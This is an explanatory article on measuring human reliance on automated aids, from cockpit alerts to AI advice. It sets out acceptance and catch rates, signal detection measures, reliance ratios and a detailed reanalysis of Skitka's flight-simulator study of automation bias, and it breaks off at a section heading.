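# How often people accept correct machine output and catch incorrect output: measurements from cockpits, control rooms and clinics

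## What is being measured

An automated aid is any machine that warns, advises, diagnoses or answers while a person makes the final decision. Examples include cockpit alerts, control-room alarms, software that suggests a diagnosis and AI models that draft legal documents. No such aid is always right, so the person using it has to tell correct output from incorrect. Two rates measure how well people do this. The acceptance rate is the share of correct outputs that the person accepts or acts on. The catch rate is the share of incorrect outputs that the person detects and does not follow. Researchers in aviation, process control and medicine have measured one or both for decades, and others have recently begun to measure them for AI models.

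A false engine-fire warning illustrates what the rates count. In an experiment that Mosier, Skitka and colleagues reported in *Automation Bias* (1998), pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which screens have replaced most of the old dials, saw an engine-fire message on the alerting display while the other instruments showed a healthy engine. The message was false, and the experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other indicators of a fire, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000).

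When an aid reports an engine fire, the pilot can shut the engine down or leave it running, and the engine may or may not be on fire. If it is burning, a pilot who shuts it down has accepted correct output, and one who dismisses the message has rejected correct output. If the engine is healthy, shutting it down means following incorrect output, and leaving it running after checking the other instruments means catching the error. A pilot who never noticed the message would also leave the healthy engine running, and a study that records only the final action will wrongly count this as a catch. Researchers can't tell which outcome occurred from the action alone. They also need a source other than the aid to establish whether there was a fire, and they call this independent answer the ground truth.

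If an engine is on fire and the alerting display stays blank, the display is wrong, because a blank display indicates that nothing needs attention. To catch the error, the pilot has to notice the fire unprompted, from the gauges or the feel of the aircraft. A blank display can be correct or incorrect, and the pilot can accept or reject it, so it has the same four outcomes as a warning.

| The aid's output | The person goes along with it | The person does not |
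|---|---|---|
| Warning, and there is a fire | Correct output accepted | Correct output rejected |
| Warning, and there is no fire | Incorrect output followed (commission error) | Incorrect output caught |
| Silence, and there is no fire | Correct output accepted | Correct output rejected |
| Silence, and there is a fire | Incorrect output followed (omission error) | Incorrect output caught |

### Omission, commission and the habits behind them

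The two errors in the table have standard definitions. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on five studies, Skitka describes an omission error as failing to notice a problem because the aid did not detect it. A commission error is following an automated directive or warning without checking it against other information, or despite contradictory information.

Silence is harder to count than a warning, because a display may stay blank for most of a flight and nobody would score each quiet second as a separate correct output. Experimenters avoid this problem by planting errors, which means deliberately inserting incorrect outputs at times they choose. In one of Skitka's studies, 40 students flew a simple simulation with a monitoring aid that was meant to prompt them when a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker on the map. Of the 100 such events in the session, the aid gave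 the right prompt for 88, no prompt for six, and a directive that contradicted the gauges or the map for the other six. The students knew that the aid was fallible and that their other instruments were always accurate, so they could find the right answer by checking those instruments.

The scoring rules in that study show how much a catch rate can depend on what the experimenter counts as a catch. On the six silent events, any response counted as noticing, even pressing the wrong button. On the six false directives, a response counted as a commission error only if it matched what the aid had directed. Because people can notice a problem without handling it properly, a stricter rule for the silent events could have lowered the catch rate but not raised it.

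Omission and commission errors also differ in what a researcher can compare them with. People miss events even without an aid, so a missed event proves little about the aid until the researcher knows how people do on the same events without it. Skitka measured this baseline by having another 40 students fly without the aid. Commission errors have no direct counterpart, because people without the aid receive no false directives to follow. A researcher can still usefully compare the accuracy of final decisions with and without the aid, but this doesn't give a count of commission errors in both groups.

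Researchers attribute both errors to a common tendency, automation bias. Mosier and colleagues use the term for omission and commission errors that arise when people treat automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", or more simply, when they rely on the aid's output instead of looking and thinking. This can happen in at least two ways, and Skitka designed three further studies partly to separate them. The pilot with the false fire message might never look at the other instruments, or might look, see that they disagree, and still give the message more weight. Either way, the pilot shuts down a healthy engine, and a count of commission errors doesn't distinguish the two cases. The remedies would presumably differ, since a prompt to check the gauges might help a pilot who never looked but not one who looked and discounted them.

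Writers on AI policy use this vocabulary more loosely. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on an automated system, and keeps omission and commission errors as its two usual forms. One of its examples is the UK Post Office scandal, in which a faulty accounting system, with no AI in it, led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. Users of the system accepted its errors despite substantial evidence against them. Another example is the first fatal US accident involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016. The driver made an omission error because he was watching a film when the system failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. He had also ignored repeated, correct alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. The same driver thus rejected correct output and failed to catch incorrect output, which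 is a good reason not to assume that the two errors come from opposite types of people.

Complacency is a narrower idea that means checking an aid less often than its known error rate warrants. A complacent operator may go for months without an error if the aid happens not to fail. A missed failure doesn't prove complacency either. When an aid fails very rarely and checking takes time away from other duties, the sensible rate of checking is low, and an operator who checks at that rate will still miss some failures. To establish complacency, a researcher needs to know both how often the operator checked and how often they should have checked, and few measurements from everyday work provide either.

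### Trust and reliance

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. Asking people how far they trust a machine is therefore not enough to show how far they rely on it. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Earlier writers had used the word for an expectation, a willingness to be vulnerable, or the state of being vulnerable, which made findings about "trust" hard to compare.

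Lee and See sort out the definitions with a framework from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude. Whether it leads to reliance also depends on workload, operators' confidence in their own skill, the time available and the effort involved. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but not have the seconds needed to switch it on. A clinician who doubts a piece of software might follow its advice because there is no time to check. A questionnaire about trust would wrongly suggest that the operator relied on the machine and the clinician did not. The acceptance rate and the catch rate measure reliance, so they record what people did.

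Trust still matters, because it guides reliance where nobody can fully understand the machine. Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do, overtrust when it exceeds the machine's capability, and distrust when it falls short. Catching errors also depends on resolution, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and functional specificity, which is how far the person trusts the machine's functions and modes separately. Without them, a reviewer who knows that a tool is right nine times in ten is well calibrated on average but can have no idea which of ten answers is wrong.

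The corresponding terms for behaviour are misuse and disuse, from Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997). Misuse is overreliance, which they say can result in monitoring failures or decision biases. Complacency belongs with the monitoring failures and automation bias with the decision biases. Disuse is neglecting or rejecting automation that could have helped. In *A Framework of Automation Use*, Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001) describe these as over-reliance and under-use, and note that both are common among operators. Lee and See give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit the controllers might have brought.

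Parasuraman and Riley define "use" as an operator voluntarily switching automation on or off, which is a broader decision than accepting or rejecting one output. The mill operators rejected a whole machine, with all its future outputs, right and wrong, while the pilot with the fire message decides about one output. For single outputs, disuse means rejecting a correct one and misuse means accepting an incorrect one. Neither can be scored for a person who has switched the aid off, because that person makes no decisions about individual outputs. Lee and See also concede that treating reliance as all or nothing is a simplification. A lawyer may keep half of a machine's draft, and a doctor may order one more test before following a suggested diagnosis.

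### Two rates, and why they go together

Appropriate reliance means accepting each output that is right and rejecting each one that is wrong. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, takes this definition from research on human-computer interaction and applies it to lawyers, whom courts now instruct to review AI-assisted filings carefully. He proposes measuring two rates for a given tool and task: how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. He adds that decades of work in "cockpits, control rooms, and clinics" have measured these quantities. The formulation is good, but the historical claim needs some care, because he supports it with reviews by Lee and See and by Parasuraman and Riley, which discuss why people trust or use machines rather than tabulate these rates. We need the individual studies to determine how much of the older work reports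 both rates, and for which tasks.

Williams uses "omission" and "commission" for errors in the machine's text rather than errors by its reader. A fabricated citation is an error of commission, and a controlling precedent left out of the draft is an error of omission. But the missing precedent, as he describes it, poses the same problem as the blank display. Nothing in the text indicates what is missing, so the reader can find it only by redoing the work that the tool was supposed to save.

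Williams regards the catch rate as the more critical of the two, which seems right for a court filing. But a person can score well on either rate alone without examining any outputs. Someone who accepts everything scores 100% on acceptance and 0% on catching, and someone who rejects everything scores the reverse. Someone who rejects four outputs in ten at random will accept about 60% of the correct ones and catch about 40% of the incorrect ones. A reported catch rate of 40% could therefore reflect real scrutiny or none, and readers need the acceptance rate on the same task to distinguish the two. Overall accuracy cannot replace these rates, because if 90 of 100 outputs are correct, a person who accepts everything makes the right decision 90 times and catches none of the incorrect outputs.

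### What each kind of evidence can supply

Planted-error experiments can measure both how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output, because the experimenter knows in advance which outputs are wrong. This requires including enough correct outputs and reporting how people responded to them. A study that includes only failures can measure only the catch rate. Planted errors are also artificial, and often more frequent than errors in real use. In Skitka's simulation, the aid failed on 12 of 100 events.

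Operating records show what people did with real outputs in daily work, on a larger scale than any laboratory study. The figure most readily available from them is the override rate, the share of all outputs, right or wrong, that users rejected. To calculate an acceptance rate for correct outputs or a catch rate for incorrect ones, someone has to go back and establish which outputs were correct. Guidance for New York legal-aid organisations, for instance, calls for tracking the percentage of AI outputs that reviewers accept at first review, and Williams objects that a high figure may reflect a reliable tool or a lenient reviewer. Accident files record errors that people failed to catch, but usually not how many errors they caught.

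Pooled analyses combine results from many studies, which makes the estimates more stable and can show whether an effect holds across tasks and professions. They can estimate either rate only if the original researchers measured it in comparable ways. If most of the studies reported how often people followed wrong advice but not how often they followed right advice, pooling cannot recover the acceptance rate.

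## How the rates are calculated

In an invented example, an automated aid produces 1,000 outputs, 900 correct and 100 incorrect. A reviewer accepts 855 of the correct outputs and catches 40 of the incorrect ones.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct output | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Incorrect output | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| All output | 915 | 85 | 1,000 |

The acceptance rate is 855 out of 900, or 95%, which makes the false rejection rate 5%. The catch rate is 40 out of 100, or 40%. The override rate, which includes all rejections, right or wrong, is 85 out of 1,000, or 8.5%. Of those 85 overrides, 40, or about 47%, were justified.

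The override rate, often the only one of these figures that operating records readily supply, mixes the catches with the false rejections:

override rate = (share of outputs that are incorrect × catch rate) + (share that are correct × false rejection rate)

8.5% = (10% × 40%) + (90% × 5%)

The 8.5% figure alone gives one equation with three unknowns: the aid's error rate, how often the reviewer accepts correct output, and how often the reviewer catches incorrect output. Even if the aid is known to be wrong 10% of the time, two unknowns remain, so reviewers with very different acceptance and catch rates could produce the same figure.

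| Incorrect outputs caught, of 100 | Correct outputs rejected, of 900 | Override rate | Catch rate | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 0 | 8.5% | 85% | 100% |
| 40 | 45 | 8.5% | 40% | 95% |
| 10 | 75 | 8.5% | 10% | 92% |
| 0 | 85 | 8.5% | 0% | 91% |

A reviewer who catches 10 errors and rejects 75 correct outputs is doing little better than rejecting at random.

The override rate also depends on how often the aid is wrong, even if the reviewer's behavior stays the same. A reviewer who accepts 95% of correct outputs and overrides 40% of incorrect ones would override 15.5% of all outputs from an aid that is wrong 30% of the time, and about 5% from an aid that is wrong 1% of the time. The share of overrides that are justified would be 77% with the first aid and 7% with the second. A manager who looked only at the overrides would therefore think the reviewer sensible when using the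 first aid but obstructive when using the second.

Checking the 85 overrides against the ground truth therefore isn't enough to find the catch rate. The 60 missed errors are among the 915 accepted outputs, so someone has to audit those too. If an auditor draws 200 accepted outputs at random and finds 13 errors, the estimate is that about 60 of the 915 are wrong, which gives a catch rate of 40%. With a sample that small, though, chance alone could put the true catch rate anywhere from about 29% to 53%. (How far review lowers the final error rate is a further question, because it depends on what replaces the rejected outputs.)

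### Discrimination and suspicion

A reviewer might catch more errors by getting better at recognising them or by rejecting more outputs. Signal detection theory, a statistical method for studying how people tell a signal from noise, measures the ability to recognise errors separately from the tendency to reject. Here the signal is an incorrect output and the response is a rejection.

In this model, every output raises some doubt in the reviewer. Incorrect outputs raise more doubt on average, but the two groups overlap because a correct output can look more suspicious than an incorrect one. In the standard version, doubt follows a bell curve with the same spread for each group, and the reviewer rejects an output whenever doubt exceeds a cutoff.

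The two rates are enough to locate that cutoff. Only 5% of correct outputs exceed it, so it lies 1.64 standard deviations above the average doubt for correct outputs. Of the incorrect outputs, 40% exceed it, so it lies 0.25 standard deviations above the average for those. The distance between the two averages is the difference, 1.39. This is the sensitivity, d′. In the usual notation, z converts a share of a bell curve into standard deviations:

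d′ = z(0.40) − z(0.05) = −0.25 − (−1.64) = 1.39

The criterion, c, is the distance from the cutoff to the point halfway between the two averages:

c = −½ × [z(0.40) + z(0.05)] = −½ × (−0.25 − 1.64) ≈ 0.95

A positive c means the reviewer is reluctant to reject. A reviewer who rejects 40% of outputs at random also has a catch rate of 40%, but a d′ of zero.

With these two numbers we can work out what it would cost to catch more errors.

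| Reviewer | Errors caught, of 100 | Correct outputs rejected, of 900 | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 40 | 45 | 1.39 | 0.95 |
| More suspicious | 60 | 115 | 1.39 | 0.44 |
| Much more suspicious | 80 | 262 | 1.39 | −0.15 |
| Better at discriminating | 60 | 45 | 1.90 | 0.70 |
| Much better at discriminating | 80 | 45 | 2.49 | 0.40 |

A reviewer who only becomes more suspicious can catch 80 errors instead of 40, but then rejects 262 correct outputs instead of 45. A reminder to be careful, or a penalty for missed errors, would presumably have this effect. To raise d′, the reviewer needs something that helps tell correct output from incorrect, such as an independent source to check against, knowledge of how the aid tends to fail, or the time to use either.

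A high criterion can be reasonable when nine outputs in ten are correct, because most doubts are then unfounded. If a missed error and a needless rejection mattered equally, the best criterion for this reviewer would be the natural logarithm of 9 (the ratio of correct to incorrect outputs) divided by d′, or about 1.58. The reviewer would then catch only 19 errors and reject about 10 correct outputs. The reviewer's actual criterion of 0.95 is best if a missed error matters about 2.4 times as much as a needless rejection. Whether a low catch rate is a fault therefore depends partly on how much each kind of mistake matters, which the rates don't measure.

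The share of appropriate decisions can rise because people get better at telling right advice from wrong, or because they accept more advice of both kinds. More acceptance alone is enough to raise the share wherever right advice is sufficiently common. An experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) illustrates why researchers need to separate these two causes. Adding explanations in ordinary language to an AI system's advice raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points with one form of the advice and by 3.8 points with another. But participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of trials without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that chance could easily produce. The explanations' effect on people's willingness to follow advice also did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. The researchers caution against concluding that explanations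 helped people tell the two apart.

The sign of c depends on which response the researchers counted, so published values may not be directly comparable. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) counts acceptance of correct advice as a hit and acceptance of incorrect advice as a false alarm. For the reviewer in the example, its formulas would give the same d′ of 1.39 but a c of −0.95, where the negative value means a readiness to accept.

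The equal spread of the two curves is also an assumption, and it can't be tested with only one pair of rates. If some errors are glaring and others nearly invisible, doubt probably varies more for incorrect outputs than for correct ones, and d′ will then change somewhat with the criterion. The formula can't be used when either rate is exactly 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. Researchers usually avoid this by adjusting the counts slightly, which can change the result considerably when a study contains only a few errors.

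### Alarms and silence

A warning system's silence is also an output, and people may treat it quite differently from an alarm. Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), distinguished compliance, which is responding when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which is carrying on as normal when it doesn't. (Lee and See use "reliance" more broadly, for any use of an aid's output.) In Meyer's example, a simplified cockpit system warns of ice in the carburettor, which can stop the engine. A pilot complies by acting on the warning, and relies on the system by assuming there is no ice while it stays silent.

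Compliance with alarms and reliance on silence both count towards the acceptance rate when the system is right. When it is wrong, compliance produces commission errors and reliance produces omission errors, and both lower the catch rate. A full account of a warning system therefore needs separate acceptance and catch rates for alarms and for silences. Compliance and reliance are closer to the criterion than to d′, since each describes a general readiness to accept one kind of output.

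Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007), explain that false alarms reduce compliance, the "cry-wolf" effect, while missed events reduce reliance on silence. Changing the threshold at which the alarm sounds usually reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Designers tend to set the threshold low because they assume that a missed hazard does more harm than a false alarm. Real hazards are also rare, which further raises the share of alarms that are false. In some systems that warn air traffic controllers of conflicts between aircraft, well over half of the alarms may be false.

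Wickens and Colcombe tested the trade-off with student pilots, who steered a cursor with a joystick while watching a small traffic display for aircraft on a conflicting course. Eighty aircraft appeared in each condition, and an imperfect alert helped the pilots spot conflicts. The simple on-off version of the alert produced the following outputs.

| Alert setting | True alerts | False alerts | Correct silences | Missed conflicts |
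|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral threshold | 36 | 10 | 24 | 10 |
| Low threshold | 42 | 16 | 18 | 4 |

Both alerts were right about 60 of the 80 aircraft, so both had an error prevalence of 25%, but that figure alone doesn't show how they differed. With the low threshold, the pilots complied less. They also did better at the steering task, which may have been because they could ignore the traffic display while the alert was silent.

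The mix of failures can also distort a combined catch rate. Suppose a pilot always catches three false alerts in four and never notices a conflict the alerting system misses. The combined catch rate would be 37.5% with the neutral threshold and 60% with the low one, even though the pilot behaves the same way in both cases. Wickens and Colcombe avoid this problem because they don't report a single catch rate. They measured response time, how well pilots told conflicts from other traffic, steering error and where the pilots looked. These measures are good evidence about attention, but nobody can convert a slower response to an alert into an acceptance rate.

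### Agreement is not reliance

Even an accurate acceptance rate can exaggerate how much an aid influences people. A doctor who has already diagnosed pneumonia will accept software's suggestion of pneumonia, but would have made the same decision without it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, object on these grounds to measuring reliance by the two rates alone. Accepting correct advice may show that a person can tell correct advice from incorrect, or only that the person and the machine happened to agree. Likewise, a person who abandons the right answer because of wrong advice has made a different mistake from one who would have been wrong anyway.

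Schemmer and colleagues separate these cases by recording each person's first answer before showing them the advice. For a question with two possible answers, there are eight combinations of first answer, advice and final answer. Their measures use only the four in which the first answer and the advice differ.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | In terms of the two rates | Schemmer and colleagues |
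|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct output accepted | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Correct output rejected | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Incorrect output caught | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Incorrect output followed | Incorrect AI reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Correct output accepted | Left out |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Correct output rejected | Left out |
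| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Incorrect output followed | Left out |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Incorrect output caught | Left out |

They then define two ratios:

relative AI reliance = cases of correct AI reliance ÷ all cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice right

relative self-reliance = cases of correct self-reliance ÷ all cases where the first answer was right and the advice wrong

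Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance can differ greatly from the acceptance and catch rates. Suppose the reviewer in the example gave a first answer to all 1,000 cases. In the 900 cases with correct outputs, the first answer was right 810 times, and the reviewer kept it each time. In the other 90, the reviewer switched to the aid's answer 45 times. The acceptance rate is still 95%, but relative AI reliance is only 50%. In the 100 cases with incorrect outputs, the first answer was right 50 times, and the reviewer kept it 40 times. In the other 50, the reviewer's first answer was also wrong, and the reviewer missed the aid's error. The catch rate is still 40%, but relative self-reliance is 80%.

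The 80% shows that the reviewer seldom gives up a right answer because of the aid. It doesn't show that the reviewer is a good safeguard, since 60 of the 100 errors still get through, 50 of them because the reviewer couldn't have solved the case anyway. Schemmer's ratios are better for judging an aid's influence, but the catch rate is the relevant figure for how much protection review provides, because an error the reviewer would also have made does as much harm as any other.

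*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments. Ten scored final decisions against the correctness of the advice, and ten used Schemmer's approach. Eight also reported an agreement fraction, the share of decisions that match the advice, and eight a switch fraction, the share of first answers that people change after seeing the advice. Neither fraction depends on whether the advice was right. In the example, the agreement fraction is 91.5% but the switch fraction is 5.5%. Ten of the 55 switches were from a right answer to a wrong one.

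Schemmer and colleagues tried out their measures with 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI model was 86% accurate overall, but the researchers chose 16 reviews per person so that the model was right on half of them. Participants who saw only the model's advice had a relative AI reliance of 29.59% and a relative self-reliance of 71.87%. For participants who also saw the words that influenced the model, the figures were 38.87% and 69.45%. The rise in relative AI reliance was borderline significant (p = 0.05), and the fall in relative self-reliance was not significant.

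The 71.87% seems doubtful as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, though the researchers interpret it that way. People kept their right answers 72% of the time, so they abandoned them for wrong advice 28% of the time, and they moved to right advice only 30% of the time. On average, they switched in about three disagreements in ten whether the advice was right or wrong, so most of the apparently high self-reliance was reluctance to switch. The signal detection formula, applied to the two averages, gives a d′ of about 0.04 for plain advice and 0.23 with the highlighted words. The highlighted words may have helped people tell right advice from wrong, which they could barely do with plain advice.

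The two ratios can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples produced higher relative AI reliance than explanations based on features of the case. But people who saw examples had lower relative self-reliance than people who saw no explanation, by between 1.0% and 24.6%. This is roughly what we would expect if examples made people more willing to follow any advice.

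### When people see the output

Whether a study can use Schemmer's ratios depends on when participants see the advice. In a sequential design, they answer, see the advice and then decide whether to revise their answer. In a concurrent design, they see the advice from the start. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 experiments used a sequential design and four used a concurrent one; some used both.

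Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, used a sequential design to compare 236 cadets at the US Military Academy with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Each participant classified ten aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail, and had seven or ten seconds for each. They then saw a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, along with a reminder of their own answer, and could confirm or revise it. To measure automation bias, the researchers counted switches to wrong AI advice. They counted only the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice, so it is fair to treat following it as an error. However, participants could not revise their answers in rounds without a recommendation, so the design does not measure how often people change their minds on a second look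 without advice.

Answering first also changes the task, because people have already done the work that the aid was meant to save and may then defend their answer. A sequential experiment could therefore make people look better at catching errors than they would be in a job where they see the aid's draft first. Randomly assigning people to one design or the other would test this most directly. One study did so with laypeople predicting whether offenders would be rearrested, but Berger and colleagues reanalysed only the half in which people answered first.

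Concurrent designs are closer to most everyday use, but they leave no record of what each person would have decided alone. Berger and colleagues infer this from a control group that doesn't see the AI model's advice. For each case, the potential for change is the share of the control group who disagree with the model. The actual change is how much lower that share is in a group that saw the advice. The inferred acceptance rate for disagreements is the actual change divided by the potential change. If 60% of the control group disagree with a correct answer but 42% of the advised group do, the actual change is 18 points out of a possible 60, so the inferred acceptance rate is 30%.

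This method gets more out of existing data, but it can detect only net movement. If advice pulls some people towards the model's answer and pushes others away, the movements partly cancel out. Small groups also make the rates less reliable. In Berger and colleagues' hotel-review data, each review had only five unaided judgements, so a single person changes the estimated disagreement by 20 percentage points. They set the rate to zero whenever the advised group moved away from the advice, which removes chance movements in one direction but not the other and so tends to inflate the average. They also set it to zero when everyone in the control group already agreed with the AI, which tends to lower the average.

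The other datasets allowed a comparison of the same person's decisions with and without advice, though not always within one sitting. In two datasets on bowel lesions, endoscopists diagnosed 504 video clips and then diagnosed them again with advice at least two weeks later. Some diagnoses may have changed only because doctors don't always give the same diagnosis when they see a clip twice.

Across all ten datasets, people switched to the AI's answer in 34% of cases where it was right and they were wrong, and kept their own answer in 80% of cases where they were right and it was wrong. Both figures cover only disagreements, which made up about a third of cases. The AI models were right 77% of the time. If people never change an answer that the AI confirms, as Berger and colleagues assume in their model, the averages imply an acceptance rate of roughly 82% and a catch rate of roughly 45% over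 all cases. The catch rate is far below 80% because when the AI was wrong, the person had often made the same mistake.

### How precise the rates are

If the outputs are independent of one another, a catch rate of 40 out of 100 has a 95% confidence interval (Wilson's method) of about 31% to 50%. The interval for the acceptance rate is much narrower, about 93% to 96%, because it comes from 900 outputs. The precision of a catch rate depends on the number of incorrect outputs, not the number of correct ones. Halving the width of its interval takes about 400 errors, which means reviewing 4,000 outputs from an aid that is wrong 10% of the time, or 40,000 from one that is wrong 1% of the time. Planting errors reduces the number of outputs that must be reviewed, and it also ensures that the right answers are known. The uncertainty carries over to d′, which in the example could plausibly be between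 1.1 and 1.7.

A reviewer who catches all 30 planted errors has a miss rate of zero in the sample, but their true miss rate may be higher. A reviewer who misses a share m of errors will catch n in a row with probability (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for m gives approximately 3 ÷ n, known as the rule of three. After 30 catches out of 30, the true miss rate could still be about 10%, and ruling out anything above 1% takes about 300 catches without a miss. When n is very small, the rule gives too high a rate, but the exact figure is still high. A student who caught all six false directives in a session like Skitka's might miss up to 39% of them in the long run, compared with 50% under the rule of three.

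These intervals assume that the judgements are independent, which is often untrue. Some people check more carefully than others, so ten judgements by one person provide less information than one judgement each by ten people. Suppose ten reviewers each judged ten of the 100 incorrect outputs, and differences between reviewers account for 20% of the variation in whether errors are caught. The usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2, or 2.8. The 100 judgements then count as about 36 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 26% to 56%. If one reviewer made all the judgements, the interval applies only to that reviewer, and no correction can extend it to others.

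Decisions can cluster by person. Kahn and colleagues had 236 cadets make 2,360 classifications, so they control for differences between individuals, and they report that their results hold whether they analyse classifications or people. Decisions can also cluster by case. If an experimenter shows everyone the same few errors and one of them is obvious, the catch rate will be high for a reason unrelated to the reviewers. One of the skin-cancer datasets that Berger and colleagues used has 480 decisions but only 24 images, so they use a statistical model that groups decisions by case.

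Repeated errors create another problem, which correcting the sample size can't solve. Someone who has seen an aid work perfectly for months doesn't expect it to fail. Once they notice a first failure, or an experimenter tells them about it, they know the aid can fail in this way and may check more closely. Wickens and Colcombe told their pilots that the alert would sometimes be wrong, and it then made 20 errors in about 14 minutes. Their results apply to people who are used to failures, and may be little help in predicting how often a pilot would catch an error after a year of correct alerts. Each person can provide only one observation of a first failure, so measuring that catch rate as precisely as in the example would take 100 people, each shown a single error after a long run of correct outputs.

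## Flight simulator and air traffic experiments

Skitka's simulation with 80 students is the most complete of the flight experiments because it gives an acceptance rate, a catch rate and an unaided baseline for the same events. Each student used a joystick to keep a circle on a moving target, which took most of their attention, while watching four gauges and a map. When one gauge entered its red zone, the student had to press that gauge's button, but when three did so together, the student had to press a reset button instead. A gauge returned to normal after ten seconds if the student didn't respond. The student also had to press a red or blue button to match each coloured marker the aircraft passed on the map.

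After two five-minute practice runs, everyone flew eight trials of just over eight minutes each. The 100 events were 56 single-gauge alerts, 22 triple-gauge alerts and 22 map markers. Half of the students also had the monitoring aid, which announced events and recommended a button. On a triple-gauge alert, for example, a false directive might direct the student to press something other than the reset button.

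| What the aid did | Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted correctly | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 | +11.18 |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 | −2.26 |
| Gave a false directive | 6 | 2.08 | about 6 | about −3.9 |
| All events | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 | +4.99 |

Students with the aid responded correctly to 94% of the events it announced correctly, while students without it responded correctly to 82% of the same events. The 94% is an acceptance rate, although the other 6% must include lapses and wrong buttons as well as deliberate rejections. Of the six events the aid failed to announce, students who had it missed 2.44 on average and so caught 59%, while those without it missed 0.18 and caught 97%. Students with the aid followed 3.92 of its six false directives on average and so caught only 35%, even though the experimenter had told them that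 the gauges and the map were always right.

Skitka's discussion gives the aided students' accuracy on the six silent events as 65%, but their mean of 2.44 misses works out to 59%. Aviation Today, reporting on the version published in 1999, gives a miss rate of 41%, which agrees with the mean. The rows of the table also add up to the reported total of 88.67 only if 59% is right. The 65% was probably a slip, since it is also the share of false directives that students followed.

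### When the aid stops helping

Overall, students responded correctly to about five more events in 100 with the aid than without it. They got 11 more right when the aid was correct and six fewer when it was wrong. Aviation Today's article reported the losses but not the gain, so its readers could easily have concluded that the students would have done better without the aid.

The aided students' total of 88.67 is also very close to 88, the number of events the aid handled correctly, and Skitka remarks on the match. But the students did not always do what the aid said. They failed to respond correctly to about five of its correct prompts and caught between five and six of its 12 errors, and these differences nearly cancelled out.

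The gain of five events may be slightly too low. Subtracting the other rows from the unaided students' total leaves 6.01 correct responses, or six after rounding, on the six events where the aided students received false directives. The unaided students had no false directives to follow, so they probably received full credit automatically. They responded correctly to only 82% of ordinary events. At that rate they would have scored 4.9 out of six, and the aid's net gain would have been about six events.

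We can also use the table to estimate how often the aid could be wrong before it stopped helping. This is our arithmetic, not a result of the experiment:

gain per correct output = 11.18 ÷ 88 = 0.127

loss per incorrect output = (2.26 + 3.92) ÷ 12 = 0.515

break-even share of incorrect output = 0.127 ÷ (0.127 + 0.515) ≈ 20%

The aid would therefore stop helping if it were wrong about one event in five. This break-even point would be about 25% if all of its errors were silences and about 16% if all were false directives. The calculation assumes that students would keep accepting correct output and catching errors at the same rates, which seems unlikely, because people who see an aid fail that often would probably check it more. It also gives every event the same weight, so an aid that prompts people about routine map markers but leads them to miss a fire could raise the total score and still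 be dangerous.

### Who followed the false directives

Students differed widely. Of the 39 aided students in the analysis, nine followed all six false directives and ten followed two or fewer (including one who followed none). If each student had followed each directive with the same 65% probability, we would expect about three to follow all six and four or five to follow two or fewer. The 35% catch rate therefore averages students who checked often with others who hardly checked at all. Allowing for these differences, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate is about 25% to 44%.

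Treating the averages as one person's results gives a d′ of about 1.2 and a criterion of about 1.0 for the aid's prompts. Students could therefore tell false prompts from correct ones to some extent, but they were reluctant to reject either.

On average, participants thought the aid announced about 81% of events and that about 82% of its directives were correct, when both figures were 94%. Since they underrated the aid and still followed most of its false directives, their errors are hard to explain as overtrust in Lee and See's sense.

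Skitka also used a questionnaire to look for attitudes associated with more errors. Students who felt that the aid took over responsibility for the gauges and the map followed more false directives (a correlation of 0.66) and missed more silent events (0.44). But they answered it after the session, so they may have been describing how they had already behaved.

The students' estimates of the aid's reliability are hard to interpret for the same reason. Students who thought the aid had given more false directives made fewer errors of both kinds. Skitka's text reverses this at one point, with the fewest errors among those who thought the aid most reliable. The correlation may show that doubt makes people check, or only that people who catch the aid's errors know how many it made.

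There was no sign that the aid freed attention for other work, a benefit that might have justified its errors. Students with the aid tracked the target no better than students without it, rated the experiment as equally difficult, and reported as much effort.

### A second person, a reminder and training

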